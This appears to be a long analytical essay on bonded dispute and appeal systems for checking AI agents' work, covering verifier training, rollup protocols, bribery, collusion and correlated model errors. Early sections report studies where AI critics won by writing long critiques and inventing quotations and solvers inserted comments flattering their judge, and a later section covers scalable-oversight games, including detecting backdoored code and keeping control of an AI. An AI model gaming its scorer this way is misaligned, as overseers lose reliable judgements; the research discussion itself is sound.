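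For programming, this method took about 192,000 test runs, against 7.86 million for a method that ran a full set of tests on every program, and it produced slightly better code. When the researchers stopped training the challenger, the solver learned to avoid the errors the challenger looked for, and the share of the challenger's tests that exposed real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds. When they replaced the outside check's rulings with random ones, the share of correct facts in the biographies fell to 60.7%, below the model's 61.9% before any training.

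Without an outside check, challengers can learn to win unfairly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model to play both solver and critic on maths problems, while a weaker, fixed model judged whether each solution was right. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high with a critic, but peaked at 72.6% and then declined without one. However, when critiques could be any length, the critic won almost every time by writing long ones. Even with a word limit, it learned to invent quotations when the judge was especially weak. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because its reward came only from winning. D has the same incentive if its only income is B's bond.

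The verifier can also learn alongside the others. *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) trains models to check images against descriptions, and freezing the verifier lowered performance by one to two points on average. But the paper warns that a verifier that keeps learning from its own judgements can reinforce its mistakes.

### Learning to please the next verifier

Training rewards whatever the scorer approves of, true or not. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the solver without a critic began adding comments that imitated the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

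A better scorer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a scorer that agreed with a panel of reference models about 80% of the time with one that agreed 92% of the time. With the weaker scorer, rewards rose sharply, but the work improved much less by the panel's judgment. The gap was smaller with the stronger scorer, though the panel still rejected some of the newly rewarded work.

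In these cases solvers and critics exploited a verifier. There is less direct evidence of verifiers exploiting a second verifier, though the conditions for it exist. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) uses one model both to judge answers and to judge those judgements, and reports that the model favours longer judgements when judging them. A verifier trained on its preferences could therefore get higher rewards by writing longer judgements. DeepSeek's rise from 0.85 to 0.96 couldn't reveal such an effect, because the second verifier was used both to train the first and to measure its improvement.

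The refund dispute shows how this could go wrong. Suppose the company trains a verifier on practice disputes about repeated refunds, and the second verifier assumes that card processors discard all repeats. Every correct ruling then loses reward. If experts label 20% of the disputes and the trainee can't tell which, correct rulings earn reward on 20% of them, and rulings that repeat the second verifier's mistake earn it on the other 80%. Each labelled dispute would have to count more than four times as much as each unlabelled one before training favoured correct rulings.

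### Training penalties compared with bonds

A bond has a similar weakness, since it encourages a verifier to be careful only if later verifiers overturn wrong rulings more often than correct ones.

| | Training penalty | Bond |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Before deployment, over many practice cases | On each task |
| What it requires | Reliable labels or a trusted second check | An owner or agent that minds losing money |
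| If the stakes rise | No change without more training | The designer can demand a larger bond |
| If the task is unfamiliar | Good habits may not carry over | The loss still applies, if later verifiers can judge the task |
| If the next verifier is biased | The trained verifier acquires the bias | Honest verifiers lose money and may leave |

Training suits AI verifiers better than bonds do in one important way, because it changes the model itself, whereas prompts that mention money have had weak and inconsistent effects on models. But training works best where labels are plentiful, as in contest mathematics, and there is no comparable archive of labeled disputes over software migrations. A bond doesn't require one, and it gives the verifier's owner a reason to improve the model or withdraw it.

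An owner could also combine bonds with training by using each slashed ruling as a training example. The bond would give the verifier a reason to check each real case carefully, and training would apply what it learned to later cases. But the labels would come from whichever verifier ruled last, so the owner would need experts to review at least a sample of them. Otherwise, a verifier that had correctly ruled for D and lost its bond on appeal would learn to rule for B next time.

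## Delay, cost and collusion in disputes

Even a verifier that never made a mistake would need time to rule, and every dispute would cost somebody money. An attacker can exploit these delays and costs without winning a dispute. Designers of rollups have studied this problem closely because rollups accept results unless someone challenges them. *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups*, a post on the research forum of the rollup Arbitrum, describes attacks that try to stop a system from confirming any result, right or wrong.

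### One honest claim against many false ones

In the earlier example, D correctly puts last month's total at $81,190. Suppose an attacker submits 100 different wrong totals under 100 names, each with a $500 bond. If the referee hears the disputes one at a time and each can last a week, D needs almost two years to defeat them all. The attack costs $50,000, and A has no confirmed total in the meantime.

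Hearing all the disputes at once removes the delay, but D must then fund them all at the same time. If each dispute requires a $100 bond and $20 in computing and fees, D must have $12,000 ready to dispute 100 false totals, or $1.2 million to dispute 10,000. D gets the bonds back after winning, but a player who runs out of money before then misses a deadline and loses.

In the original scheme by Canetti and colleagues, honest participants can't easily share this work, because a claim is only a final answer. An attacker could submit the correct total, pose as D's ally and lose on purpose. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken*, a post by a contributor to the rollup project Cartesi, observes that such a procedure identifies dishonest participants but doesn't show that their claims are false.

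Newer designs require each claim to include a hash of the computation's history along with the final answer. Anyone who defends the claim must prove that each reply fits this hash, so someone who only pretends to defend the claim can't sabotage it with false replies. Honest strangers can then take turns defending the same claim without trusting each other.

### BoLD, Dave and BATTLE

*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) presents the protocol that Arbitrum has used since February 2025. The honest claim is tested against all its rivals at the same time, and it wins once it has spent a total of seven days with no unanswered objection. Stalling doesn't help the attacker, because time spent waiting for the attacker's reply counts toward the seven days. According to Arbitrum, a result becomes final within 14 days even if someone disputes it at the last moment of its seven-day window.

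This speed is expensive. Submitting a claim requires a bond of 3,600 ether, or about $9.2 million at the exchange rate in Arbitrum's documentation. Narrowing the dispute to one step takes two further levels, with bonds of 555 and 79 ether. An attacker who posts ten false claims at the top level can force the defenders to post ten bonds at the next. The attacker then puts up 36,000 ether and the defenders put up 5,550. With fees included, Arbitrum estimates that defenders need $1 for every $6.46 the attacker spends. Defenders can pool their money through a smart contract. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would be safer, but would require a bond of a million ether.

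Arbitrum also set the size of its top bond to make delay expensive for attackers. One dispute delays every withdrawal from the rollup, which held about $3.4 billion in October 2024. At 5% annual interest, a week's delay would cost users up to $3.27 million, well below the bond the attacker would lose.

*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) uses a tournament instead. In the recommended settings, claims are sorted into groups of four, and each claim plays the other three in its group at once in an 18-hour round. A claim that fails to win its group stays in the tournament, because the attacker may have blocked the honest side's messages. Forcing the honest claim to fail this way takes at least eight hours of blocking, and the design assumes that the attacker can block messages for at most a week in total, so Dave eliminates a claim after 21 failures. It groups claims with similar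 records, which stops the attacker from sacrificing its worst claims to protect its best ones.

A million false claims would cost the attacker 3 million ether in lost bonds. The honest side would need a 3-ether bond and about 7 ether for fees. The dispute would last up to five weeks, or seven if the attacker also used its full week of blocking. Nehab and colleagues calculate that defending BoLD against an attack of the same size would take 461,539 ether but only one week. They work for Cartesi, which competes with Arbitrum, but their figure is close to what Arbitrum's own ratio implies.

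Dave's low bonds make it easy for an honest stranger to take part, but they also make it cheap to delay a result. Fifteen false claims would cost an attacker 45 ether, or about $115,000 at the same exchange rate, and could stretch a dispute to 22 days, about two weeks longer than an undisputed result takes. On a rollup of Arbitrum's size, the extra wait could cost users about $7 million. Nehab and colleagues propose a variation that would roughly halve the delays, but they haven't proved that its worst case is as good as they expect.

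*BATTLE* (Lerner and Futoransky, 2025) lets the honest side pay for later disputes with its winnings from earlier ones. Rival claims first go through a knockout bracket. The defender of the surviving claim then faces all its challengers, in rounds that can double in size. Suppose the defender starts with $200, each dispute needs a $200 bond, and each win earns another $200 after costs. The defender can afford one dispute in the first round, two in the second and four in the third. After ten rounds it has won 1,023 disputes without adding to the original $200 from outside.

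Doubling keeps the number of rounds small, but each round can be slow. In *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025), a version for a blockchain that supports much more limited programs, the knockout phase takes up to 60 days for about 1,000 participants if each step gets a day. With enough money to fight 16 disputes at once, this falls to about 36 days. The second phase has a deadline of 5R + 2 days for R rounds, so ten rounds could add another 52 days. The bond must at least cover the cost of publishing evidence, which Lerner and Futoransky put at about $160 per dispute at September 2025 fees. The fixed starting sum protects someone defending a claim, but a challenger who wants to contest every false claim needs more money as the number of false claims grows, unless the system limits how many tournaments can run at once.

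| Design | Longest delay | What the honest side needs | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dispute at a time | About a week per false claim | One bond at a time | Few people submit false claims |
| BoLD | One extra week | 3,600 ether to submit a claim, then about $1 for every $6.46 the attacker spends | Defenders can pool enough money and answer every false claim at once |
| Dave | Five to seven weeks against a million false claims | A 3-ether bond and about 7 ether in fees | The attacker can block messages for a week in total |
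| BATTLE for Bitcoin | About 60 days for the first phase with 1,000 participants | A fixed starting sum for defending a claim | Nobody can block a message for a whole step, and winnings are available at once |

All three remedies also assume that the honest side wins every dispute it can afford to fight. That assumption is reasonable for exact computations, but AI verifiers make mistakes. If they wrongly accept 10% of baseless challenges, and their mistakes are independent, correct code has only a 35% chance of surviving ten such challenges. More money wouldn't help B, so the rules would have to limit repeated challenges, for example by combining all those that allege the same bug.

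### Why rollups wait a week

A challenge window must be long enough for an honest objection to reach the blockchain. On Ethereum, an attacker with enough control over the network could keep objections out of every block, but users could eventually agree to continue with a version of the chain that excludes the attacker. The Ethereum community generally believes this would take no more than seven days, and the major rollups set their windows accordingly.

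Bribery is another way to block an objection. Berger, Felten and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs*, model an attacker who pays whoever assembles each block to leave out the defender's message. The defender offers a fee for inclusion, and the attacker sees the offer and can match it. If the window contains T blocks and the defender must make N moves, the attacker has to win T − N + 1 blocks. The defender's best plan is to offer an equal share of its budget, D, for each move. An attacker with budget A can then force a win only if

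A ≥ D × (T − N + 1)/N

A week contains about 50,000 blocks, and an honest party in BoLD needs at most about 60 moves. The honest party therefore needs about $12 million against an attacker willing to spend $10 billion. If 2% of block producers follow the standard software's rules for choosing messages, blocking becomes far more expensive, and the honest party needs only $5.6 million. A proposed change to Ethereum would let about 20 participants each insist on including a message, and less than $1 million would then be enough.

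Berger and colleagues don't recommend a particular window. By their formula, with the same attacker and 60 moves, the defender would need about $84 million if the window were shortened to one day and $2.5 billion if it were shortened to one hour. These figures are rough because the model covers only one challenge at a time and leaves out some of Ethereum's fees.

A dispute over the migration is much smaller. If $1,500 is at stake and D only has to file one message, then by the formula a budget of just over $5 is enough for D in a one-hour window. The length of the window would then depend mainly on how long D needs to find the double refund. A company that kept its own records instead of using a public blockchain would have even less reason to copy the seven-day window.

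### When the next step cannot wait

Agents often need a result within minutes so that they can start the next task. If three agents in a delegation chain each wait a week for the previous result to become final, the chain takes three weeks. Last-minute disputes under BoLD's limits would extend this to six weeks.

Starting early makes sense if mistakes are cheap to undo. Suppose waiting a week costs A $350, there is a 2% chance that someone will find an error in B's code during the window, and reversing the damage would cost $1,000. The expected cost of going ahead is $20, so A shouldn't wait. If the damage were $50,000, the expected cost would be $1,000 and A should wait. A could also send a small share of payments through the new code during the window to limit the number of duplicate refunds.

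Somebody who has already checked the result has less reason to wait for the window to close. Operators of bridges, which move money between blockchains, therefore pay customers at once from their own funds and claim the money back when the window closes. Similarly, an agent that had inspected B's code could sell A insurance for the week. The insurer would take almost no risk on exact computations, but on a migration it could miss the same bug as everyone else.

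Delay also complicates the choice of the challenger's bond. If postponing the migration by a week costs the company $20,000, a competitor could cause that loss by filing a baseless challenge and forfeiting $100. By Arbitrum's reasoning, the bond should be more than $20,000. But in the earlier example with a $500 solver's bond and 10% of rulings wrong, any challenger's bond above $4,500 discouraged even valid challenges. A much larger solver's bond would resolve the conflict, though B might not be able to afford it. Faster rulings would reduce the cost of delay.

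### When winning does not pay

The honest side can also win quickly and still earn almost nothing. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) studies disputes in which several challengers find the same error and the first to finish a dispute takes the reward. A cheating solver can influence who finishes first because it takes part in every dispute.

The simplest form of collusion is for the solver to challenge itself. Suppose solver B knows its work is wrong and sees D file a challenge. B files a second challenge under a different name and quickly loses to it. If the whole bond goes to the winner, B gets its bond back, and D receives nothing despite proving the error.

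B can achieve almost the same result without a second identity by auctioning the right to finish first, which Lee models as a second-price auction. Suppose B would lose a $500 bond and a $100 deposit, so the reward is $600. Five challengers value the right to finish first at between $570 and $600, depending on their costs. On average, the winner pays B $590 and keeps a surplus of $5 before the cost of bidding, so B loses $10 instead of $600. With more bidders or a more generous reward rule, B recovers a larger share of its deposits.

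Lee's condition for joining the auction is too generous, because it compares the cost of bidding with the winner's $5 surplus, and each of the five challengers wins only a fifth of the time. Bidding is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than $1. Higher costs would keep some challengers away, but B would still lose only about $20 if two of them bid.

Lee proposes two repairs. The first holds the reward in escrow until every challenge to the result has finished, then divides it by a rule set in advance. Finishing first then has no value, so B has nothing to auction. An attacker could still watch for incoming challenges and add its own to claim a share, so the second repair hides challengers' decisions with a commit-reveal pattern. This makes it harder for B to react to D's challenge but requires extra transactions. B could still file a hidden challenge every time it cheats, so the protection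 also depends on the rule for dividing the reward.

An equal split would let B collect most of the money by using many names. TrueBit's falling jackpot discourages this by halving the total payout for each additional challenger. With a $500 bond, D would receive $500 if it were the only challenger. If B added one false challenger, the two challengers would receive $125 each and B would lose $375. But B could also use false challengers to punish D. Three of them would reduce D's share to about $16, less than the $20 it spent on looking.

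Burning part of the bond is simpler. If half is burned, B loses at least that half even when it challenges itself. In the earlier example, deterring B from a $1,000 gain with a 50% chance of exposure required a bond of more than $1,000. If B could always recover the unburned half, that minimum would double to $2,000. D would also receive only half the bond, so the minimum bond needed to attract D doubles too.

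Arbitrum goes much further, though it sends the money to a community treasury instead of burning it. Defenders share 1% of what the attacker forfeits, in proportion to the bonds they posted, and they get their fees back. Arbitrum says larger rewards would encourage honest participants to waste resources racing each other. The low reward also makes self-challenges useless. A 1% reward may be enough for people who would lose their own savings if a false claim succeeded, but D has no such stake in the company's refunds and would earn only $5 from B's bond.

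### Bribing a verifier

B could also bribe the verifier to make a false ruling. Suppose B would keep $1,500 by winning (its $500 bond and a $1,000 fee for the job), and the verifier has a $300 bond. As in the earlier example, later verifiers overturn 60% of wrong rulings and 10% of correct ones. Ruling for B raises the verifier's chance of losing its bond by 50 percentage points, so it needs a bribe of at least $150. The false ruling raises B's chance of finally winning from 10% to 40%, which is worth $450 to B. Both therefore profit from any bribe between $150 and $450.

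A verifier's bond of more than $900 would prevent this, and so would more accurate appeals. If later verifiers overturned 90% of wrong rulings and 5% of correct ones, the false ruling would be worth only $75 to B, while the verifier would want at least $255 with the original $300 bond.

Random selection makes it harder to arrange a bribe in advance. If the network draws the panel after the dispute opens, an attacker who controls 20% of a large pool has a 10% chance of controlling a majority of three verifiers and a 3% chance of controlling a majority of seven. Random selection doesn't stop B from approaching the panel after the draw, so the network should also keep the members' identities secret until they have ruled.

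These defences work only for disputes below a certain value. *Accord* (2026), a design for juries on the Solana blockchain, sets that value at the cost of bribing the jurors or of acquiring a majority of the stake, whichever is lower, and warns applications not to submit disputes worth more. In its example, three jurors decide who gets $2,000 held for a freelance job, and each juror in the majority earns about $7 plus a share of any penalties. Because the fees are so small, the jury's resistance to bribery depends almost entirely on the jurors' stakes and the threat of an appeal, which either side can file within 72 hours.

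### How often disputes happen

The studies of BoLD, Dave and BATTLE calculate what attacks would cost but don't count real disputes. Arbitrum's validators submit a claim about once an hour, or roughly 8,760 a year, so even one dispute a month would affect only about 0.1% of claims. Before BoLD, only approved participants could submit or challenge claims on Arbitrum, so its earlier record is weak evidence of how a system open to anyone would fare.

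A low number of disputes would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that large bonds deter false claims, or that few people are checking. Arbitrum partly guards against too little checking, because its nodes check claims by default and anyone can run one without posting a bond. But according to its documentation, validators may still rely on others to check claims, and future versions could reward validators for passing attention tests.

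## Where reliability is lost as disputes escalate

An appeal can correct a wrong ruling or overturn a right one. Whether five rulings on B's code are more reliable than one depends on which rulings people appeal and whether later verifiers repeat the mistakes of earlier ones.

### When appeals improve accuracy

Suppose every verifier is right 80% of the time and considers the dispute afresh. If the loser always appeals and the rules allow five rulings, only the fifth counts, so the final decision is still right 80% of the time.

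Earlier rulings add accuracy only if people appeal selectively. Let a be the accuracy of the first verifier and b the accuracy of the second. Let p_w be the chance that somebody appeals a wrong ruling, and p_c the chance that somebody appeals a correct one. If the rules allow one appeal, the final accuracy is

a(1 − p_c) + a × p_c × b + (1 − a) × p_w × b

These terms cover correct rulings that nobody appeals, correct rulings that survive an appeal, and wrong rulings that an appeal corrects. When a and b are equal, the appeal improves accuracy only if p_w exceeds p_c. The table shows the result when every verifier is right 80% of the time.

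| Wrong rulings appealed | Correct rulings appealed | One appeal allowed | Two | Three | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 91.2% | 95.0% | 96.3% | 97.0% |
| 50% | 40% | 81.6% | 82.3% | 82.6% | 82.8% |
| 30% | 50% | 76.8% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 74.1% |

The last row could arise if cheats had more money for appeals than honest participants. Every additional round would then make the outcome worse.

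In the first row, every appeal replaces a ruling that has a 47% chance of being right with one that has an 80% chance. Later rounds add less in total because only about a third of rulings are appealed, so few disputes reach a third appeal. Accuracy stops at 97% because one wrong ruling in ten is never appealed.

Appealing to a less accurate verifier can still help, but only if people are selective about which rulings they appeal. If the first verifier is right 95% of the time and the second 80%, people must be more than 4.75 times as likely to appeal a wrong ruling as a correct one.

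Shavell (1995) argues in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that courts let the losing side start an appeal because litigants know something about which decisions are wrong, so the higher court needs to hear only some of the cases. Hearing those appeals can be cheaper than improving every trial.

A $100 bond should deter AI agents too from appealing when they know their case is bad, but B believed that its refund code worked. B would have appealed a correct ruling for D as readily as D would have appealed a wrong ruling for B. Overconfident agents could therefore push p_c close to p_w, which would remove most of the benefit of appeals.

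An appeal can itself be evidence that the ruling was wrong. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996) responds to Edward Schwartz's criticism of the assumption that appeal judges infer nothing from the appeal. With the appeal rates in the table's first row, 53% of appealed rulings are wrong, so a verifier who hadn't read the file would do slightly better by overturning them all than by upholding them all. But if verifiers did this, every loser would appeal, and an appeal would no longer be a sign of error.

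### Errors that never reach a dispute

Appeals can't correct an error that nobody reports, and unreported errors accumulate when a task has many parts. Suppose an agent divides a large migration into 20 sub-tasks, each with a 2% chance of containing an undetected error. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 are right is 0.98^20, or about 67%. With 100 sub-tasks, it falls to 13%. For a 95% chance that all 20 are right, each could have an error rate of at most about 0.26%.

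Better rulings reduce this rate only up to a point. Suppose solvers get 10% of sub-tasks wrong and checkers challenge 90% of those errors. The table uses the same verifiers as before and the appeal rates from the first row of the previous table. It leaves out mistaken challenges to correct work.

| How disputes end | Error left in each sub-task | All 20 sub-tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| One ruling | 2.8% | 57% |
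| One appeal allowed | 1.8% | 70% |
| Unlimited appeals | 1.3% | 77% |
| Verifiers who are never wrong | 1.0% | 82% |

If checkers found 95% of errors instead of 90%, a single appeal would achieve 76%, almost as much as unlimited appeals. A designer might therefore do better to spend extra money on more checking than on another level of appeal.

Real errors are often related, as when B makes the same wrong assumption throughout the migration. When errors are related, the chance that everything is right is higher than these figures suggest, but a failure affects many sub-tasks at once. A test of the whole system can catch errors missed by checks of its parts. If such a test caught 80% of faulty migrations, the chance of accepting a faulty one would fall from 33% to about 7%.

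Dividing up the work can also introduce errors. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a system in which a language model split maths problems into parts and ordinary software checked the solutions. The system solved 16, 15 and 13 out of 20 problems in three runs, while the same kind of model without it solved all 20 every time. The checking software had passed all 42 of its own tests, but the model sometimes gave it the wrong sub-problems to check. The problems were too easy to show any benefit from checking. Still, the result suggests a risk in following the advice from Tomašev and colleagues to split tasks until somebody can check each piece, because every piece can pass while the whole is wrong.

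### When the next challenge costs too much

A wrong ruling also survives if challenging it costs more than the challenger can expect to win. Shi and Joo address this with a condition that adds up the expected profits from challenges at successive levels:

Σ δ^t × (P_e,t × B_t − F_t) > 0, where F_t = γ^t × F_0

Here t is the number of levels above the first, so t = 0 is the challenge to the solver's result. At level t, the error probability is P_e,t, the bond is B_t and the falsification cost is F_t. The discount factor δ reduces the weight of later profits, and γ is the factor by which the falsification cost changes from one level to the next.

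Shi and Joo write that the expected value of exposing an error must stay positive at every level, but their formula requires only that the total be positive. Suppose the error probability is 50% and the bond is $100 at every level, the first challenge costs $10, the cost doubles with each further challenge, and δ is 0.9.

| What the challenger disputes | Expected prize | Cost | Profit | Discounted profit | Running total |
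|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The solver's result | $50 | $10 | $40 | $40.00 | $40.00 |
| The first ruling | $50 | $20 | $30 | $27.00 | $67.00 |
| The second ruling | $50 | $40 | $10 | $8.10 | $75.10 |
| The third ruling | $50 | $80 | −$30 | −$21.87 | $53.23 |
| The fourth ruling | $50 | $160 | −$110 | −$72.17 | −$18.94 |

The total for the first four levels is about $53, so the condition holds. But an agent that disputed the third ruling would expect to lose $30. D's profit at the first level doesn't offset that loss, because D and the later challenger are different agents with separate accounts.

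If nobody will challenge the third ruling, the third verifier's bond gives it no reason to be careful. Appealing the second ruling is then less worthwhile, so an unprofitable challenge at one level can make the levels below it less reliable.

Heavier discounting makes the condition easier to meet, which is the opposite of what a designer would want. When δ is 0.5, the total stays positive for nine levels, although only the first three challenges are profitable.

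A sound version would apply the falsification condition to each level separately. In this example, the bond behind the third ruling would have to exceed $160. If costs kept doubling, the bond at the tenth level would have to exceed $10,240.

Costs don't have to rise, though. In the refund dispute, D had already simulated the timeout, and G only had to add a point about reference numbers. If each challenge cost half as much as the one before, every level in the example would be profitable. Shi and Joo don't say whether they expect γ to be above or below one. γ is probably below one when a dispute narrows to a smaller question, and above one when each appeal needs a larger panel or a more expensive expert.

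### When verifiers make the same mistakes

The accuracy figures so far, including those for majority votes, assume that verifiers make independent mistakes. In the earlier example of three agents that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time if their mistakes are independent. If they all reach the same verdict in 60% of disputes and judge independently in the rest, the majority is right 83.8% of the time (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 89.6%), less than four percentage points better than a single agent.

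Shared mistakes reduce the benefit of appeals even more. Suppose verifiers are 80% accurate overall but all get the same 10% of disputes wrong, perhaps because they all rule as if card processors discard repeated requests. If 90% of wrong rulings and 20% of correct ones are appealed, unlimited appeals would raise accuracy to 88.6%, compared with 97.0% if their mistakes were independent. No number of appeals to similar verifiers could raise it above 90%.

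Language models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, which usually had ten options and was tested on 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

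Choosing verifiers from different companies helps only a little. In the first data set, two models from the same company agreed on their wrong answers about two percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs. Accuracy had a larger effect, with agreement rising by more than five points when one model's accuracy was a standard deviation higher. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. A delegator who wants verifiers that are accurate and unlikely to share errors may therefore have to compromise.

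These models are now old, but more recent tests have found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. This seems encouraging for challenge games, in which a single agent can dispute everyone else's answer, although some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses that an agent could not justify to a verifier. The verifier must also be able to recognise the right answer.

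Agreement on wrong answers isn't quite the right measure for Shi and Joo's game, where verifiers choose between only two sides. Two wrong verifiers then always agree, so the important question is how often they are wrong about the same disputes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures this for nine AI judges. The 2026 paper reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of any two judges, where 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated and 1 that they always erred together. For n judges with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of evidence is

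n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For nine judges, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because the result can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

A unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed.

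Escalating only close votes can improve a panel's accuracy with few extra checks, but it leaves unanimous mistakes uncorrected. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), replacing one of seven AI judges with a vote based on a different kind of check raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points in cases where the original vote was 4–3. Replacing one vote could not change the outcome when the margin was wider, as it was in 84% of cases.

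*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that could help set the minimum diversity standards that Shi and Joo want. The measure is the share of cases in which two models give the same wrong answer, out of all cases in which at least one of them is wrong. For two verifiers who are each wrong 20% of the time and choose between two sides, the share would be 11% if their errors were independent and 100% if they always erred together. A company could calculate this from old disputes with known answers before admitting a new verifier to the pool.

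A verifier with different evidence or a different method may help more than one that only uses a different model, as the rule-based checker did with the altered dossiers. In the refund dispute, a second verifier that ran the code against the card processor's test system would be less likely to repeat the first one's mistake than one that only read the file.

### Chains of increasingly capable models

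Escalation usually moves a dispute to a verifier at least as capable as the last. Some researchers have instead proposed a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how often such a chain would succeed.

They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict who will win from the difference between two players' scores. If the overseer's rating in a particular oversight task is E_G and the rating of the model it oversees is E_H, the overseer succeeds with probability

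p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points lower therefore succeeds one time in 11. In a chain, every step must succeed, so the overall probability is the product of the probabilities for each step:

p_win = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

More steps mean a smaller capability gap at each step, but also more chances to fail. The best number of steps depends on whether the task favours the overseer when the two models are equally capable. The table gives the formula's results for a total gap of 400 points, assuming skill at the task rises one point for each point of general capability.

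| Overseer's advantage between equally capable models | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| 200 points | 24.0% | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| 400 points | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% |

Engels and colleagues prove that one step of oversight is best when the task favours neither side, and they found that the same appears to hold whenever it favours the model under oversight. A chain of overseers is therefore useful only if the task is easier for the overseer.

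Engels and colleagues then measured how language models performed in four games and used the results to estimate how often the best chain would succeed across a 400-point gap in general capability.

| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program has hidden functions | 10.0% |
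| Wargames | Keep control of an AI system in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge would be right 50% of the time by guessing. More encouragingly, judges improved with general capability while debaters hardly did. The result most relevant to B's migration is from Backdoor Code, where the models writing the programs gained more from extra capability than the models auditing them.

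These figures are rough. The experiments tested only single steps, and the estimates for chains assume that success at one step doesn't affect the next. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were much weaker than today's. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the trends they measured would continue for stronger models.

The product formula doesn't apply to appeals, where a later verifier can correct an earlier mistake. It fits a delegation chain better, because one false report can mislead every agent above it.

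### Who has the last word

Earlier rulings can also follow the final authority's views even when no case reaches it. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models judges who want to depart from the correct decision but also want to avoid an appeal. Suppose B owes A compensation for the duplicate refunds, and the final authority would set it at $1,000. There are three levels of appeal, each costing $50, and all the judges below the final authority favour B.

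The judge just below the final authority can award $950, because A would gain nothing by spending $50 to recover another $50. The judge below that can award $900, and the first judge $850. In general, the first decision can differ from the final authority's by as much as the total cost of all the appeals. Nobody appeals here even though A is $150 short, so a lack of appeals doesn't show that rulings are accurate. If someone else paid for the appeals, the first judge would have to award the full $1,000.

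Shavell assumes that the final authority is right and that everyone can predict its decision. If people are unsure what it would decide, the first judge aims for its average decision. If the authority is biased, the lower judges follow its bias. In the migration, if verifiers expect the head of payments to believe that card processors discard all repeats, they have a reason to rule for B, even if nobody ever asks the head of payments.

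Yin suggests three things that could end a chain of judges without requiring us to simply trust the last one: a program that can settle the question by fixed rules, such as a proof checker; a definition; or an agreed standard, like those for units of measurement. Another language model doesn't qualify, because its errors are likely to resemble those of the models it judges. The result of running a program can qualify, so running B's code with a simulated timeout could settle whether it sends a refund twice.

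It couldn't settle whether the migration is free of other errors. Yin gives the example of an equation with the solutions 0 and 2. If a model answers "2", substituting 2 into the equation confirms that it works but doesn't show that 0 is missing. Software that finds every solution would show this, but no such software exists for open questions about the world, such as whether refunds will work as before in every situation a customer might create. Yin's scheme classifies the basis for a verdict but doesn't estimate how often such verdicts are right.

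### UMA and Polymarket

In UMA, the bonded challenge system that settles bets on Polymarket, a proposed outcome becomes final if nobody disputes it within a period of two hours to two days. If a dispute goes to a vote, holders of UMA's digital tokens make the final decision. This commit-reveal vote takes 48 to 96 hours, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026).

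Most proposals are never disputed. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) examined one group of Polymarket's markets and found that more than 99.7% of first proposals matched the final settlement in each month from September to November 2025. In November there were only 64 disputes over about 27,400 proposals. But a proposal that nobody disputes automatically becomes the settlement, so this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. Checking may also depend on few people, since a single blockchain address made two-thirds of the proposals in September.

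When disputes do reach a vote, they are often decided on timing rather than on the facts. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) classified 3,323 UMA decisions from before June 2026. About 54% were "too early", meaning voters considered the proposal premature, while 25% were "yes" and 19% were "no". Shi and Joo's rules have no equivalent of "too early".

Several large disputes turned on what a question meant:

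- In 2025, traders disagreed about whether a dark jacket and trousers worn by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, counted as a suit. More than $200 million had been traded. UMA's final ruling was "no", although Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* (2026) notes that several news outlets had called it a suit.
- The company Strategy sold 32 bitcoin in the last week of May 2026 but reported the sale on 1 June. Polymarket had asked whether it would sell any by 31 May. Two proposals of "no" were disputed, and the case went to a vote. Polymarket then added a note that confirmation after the deadline didn't count.
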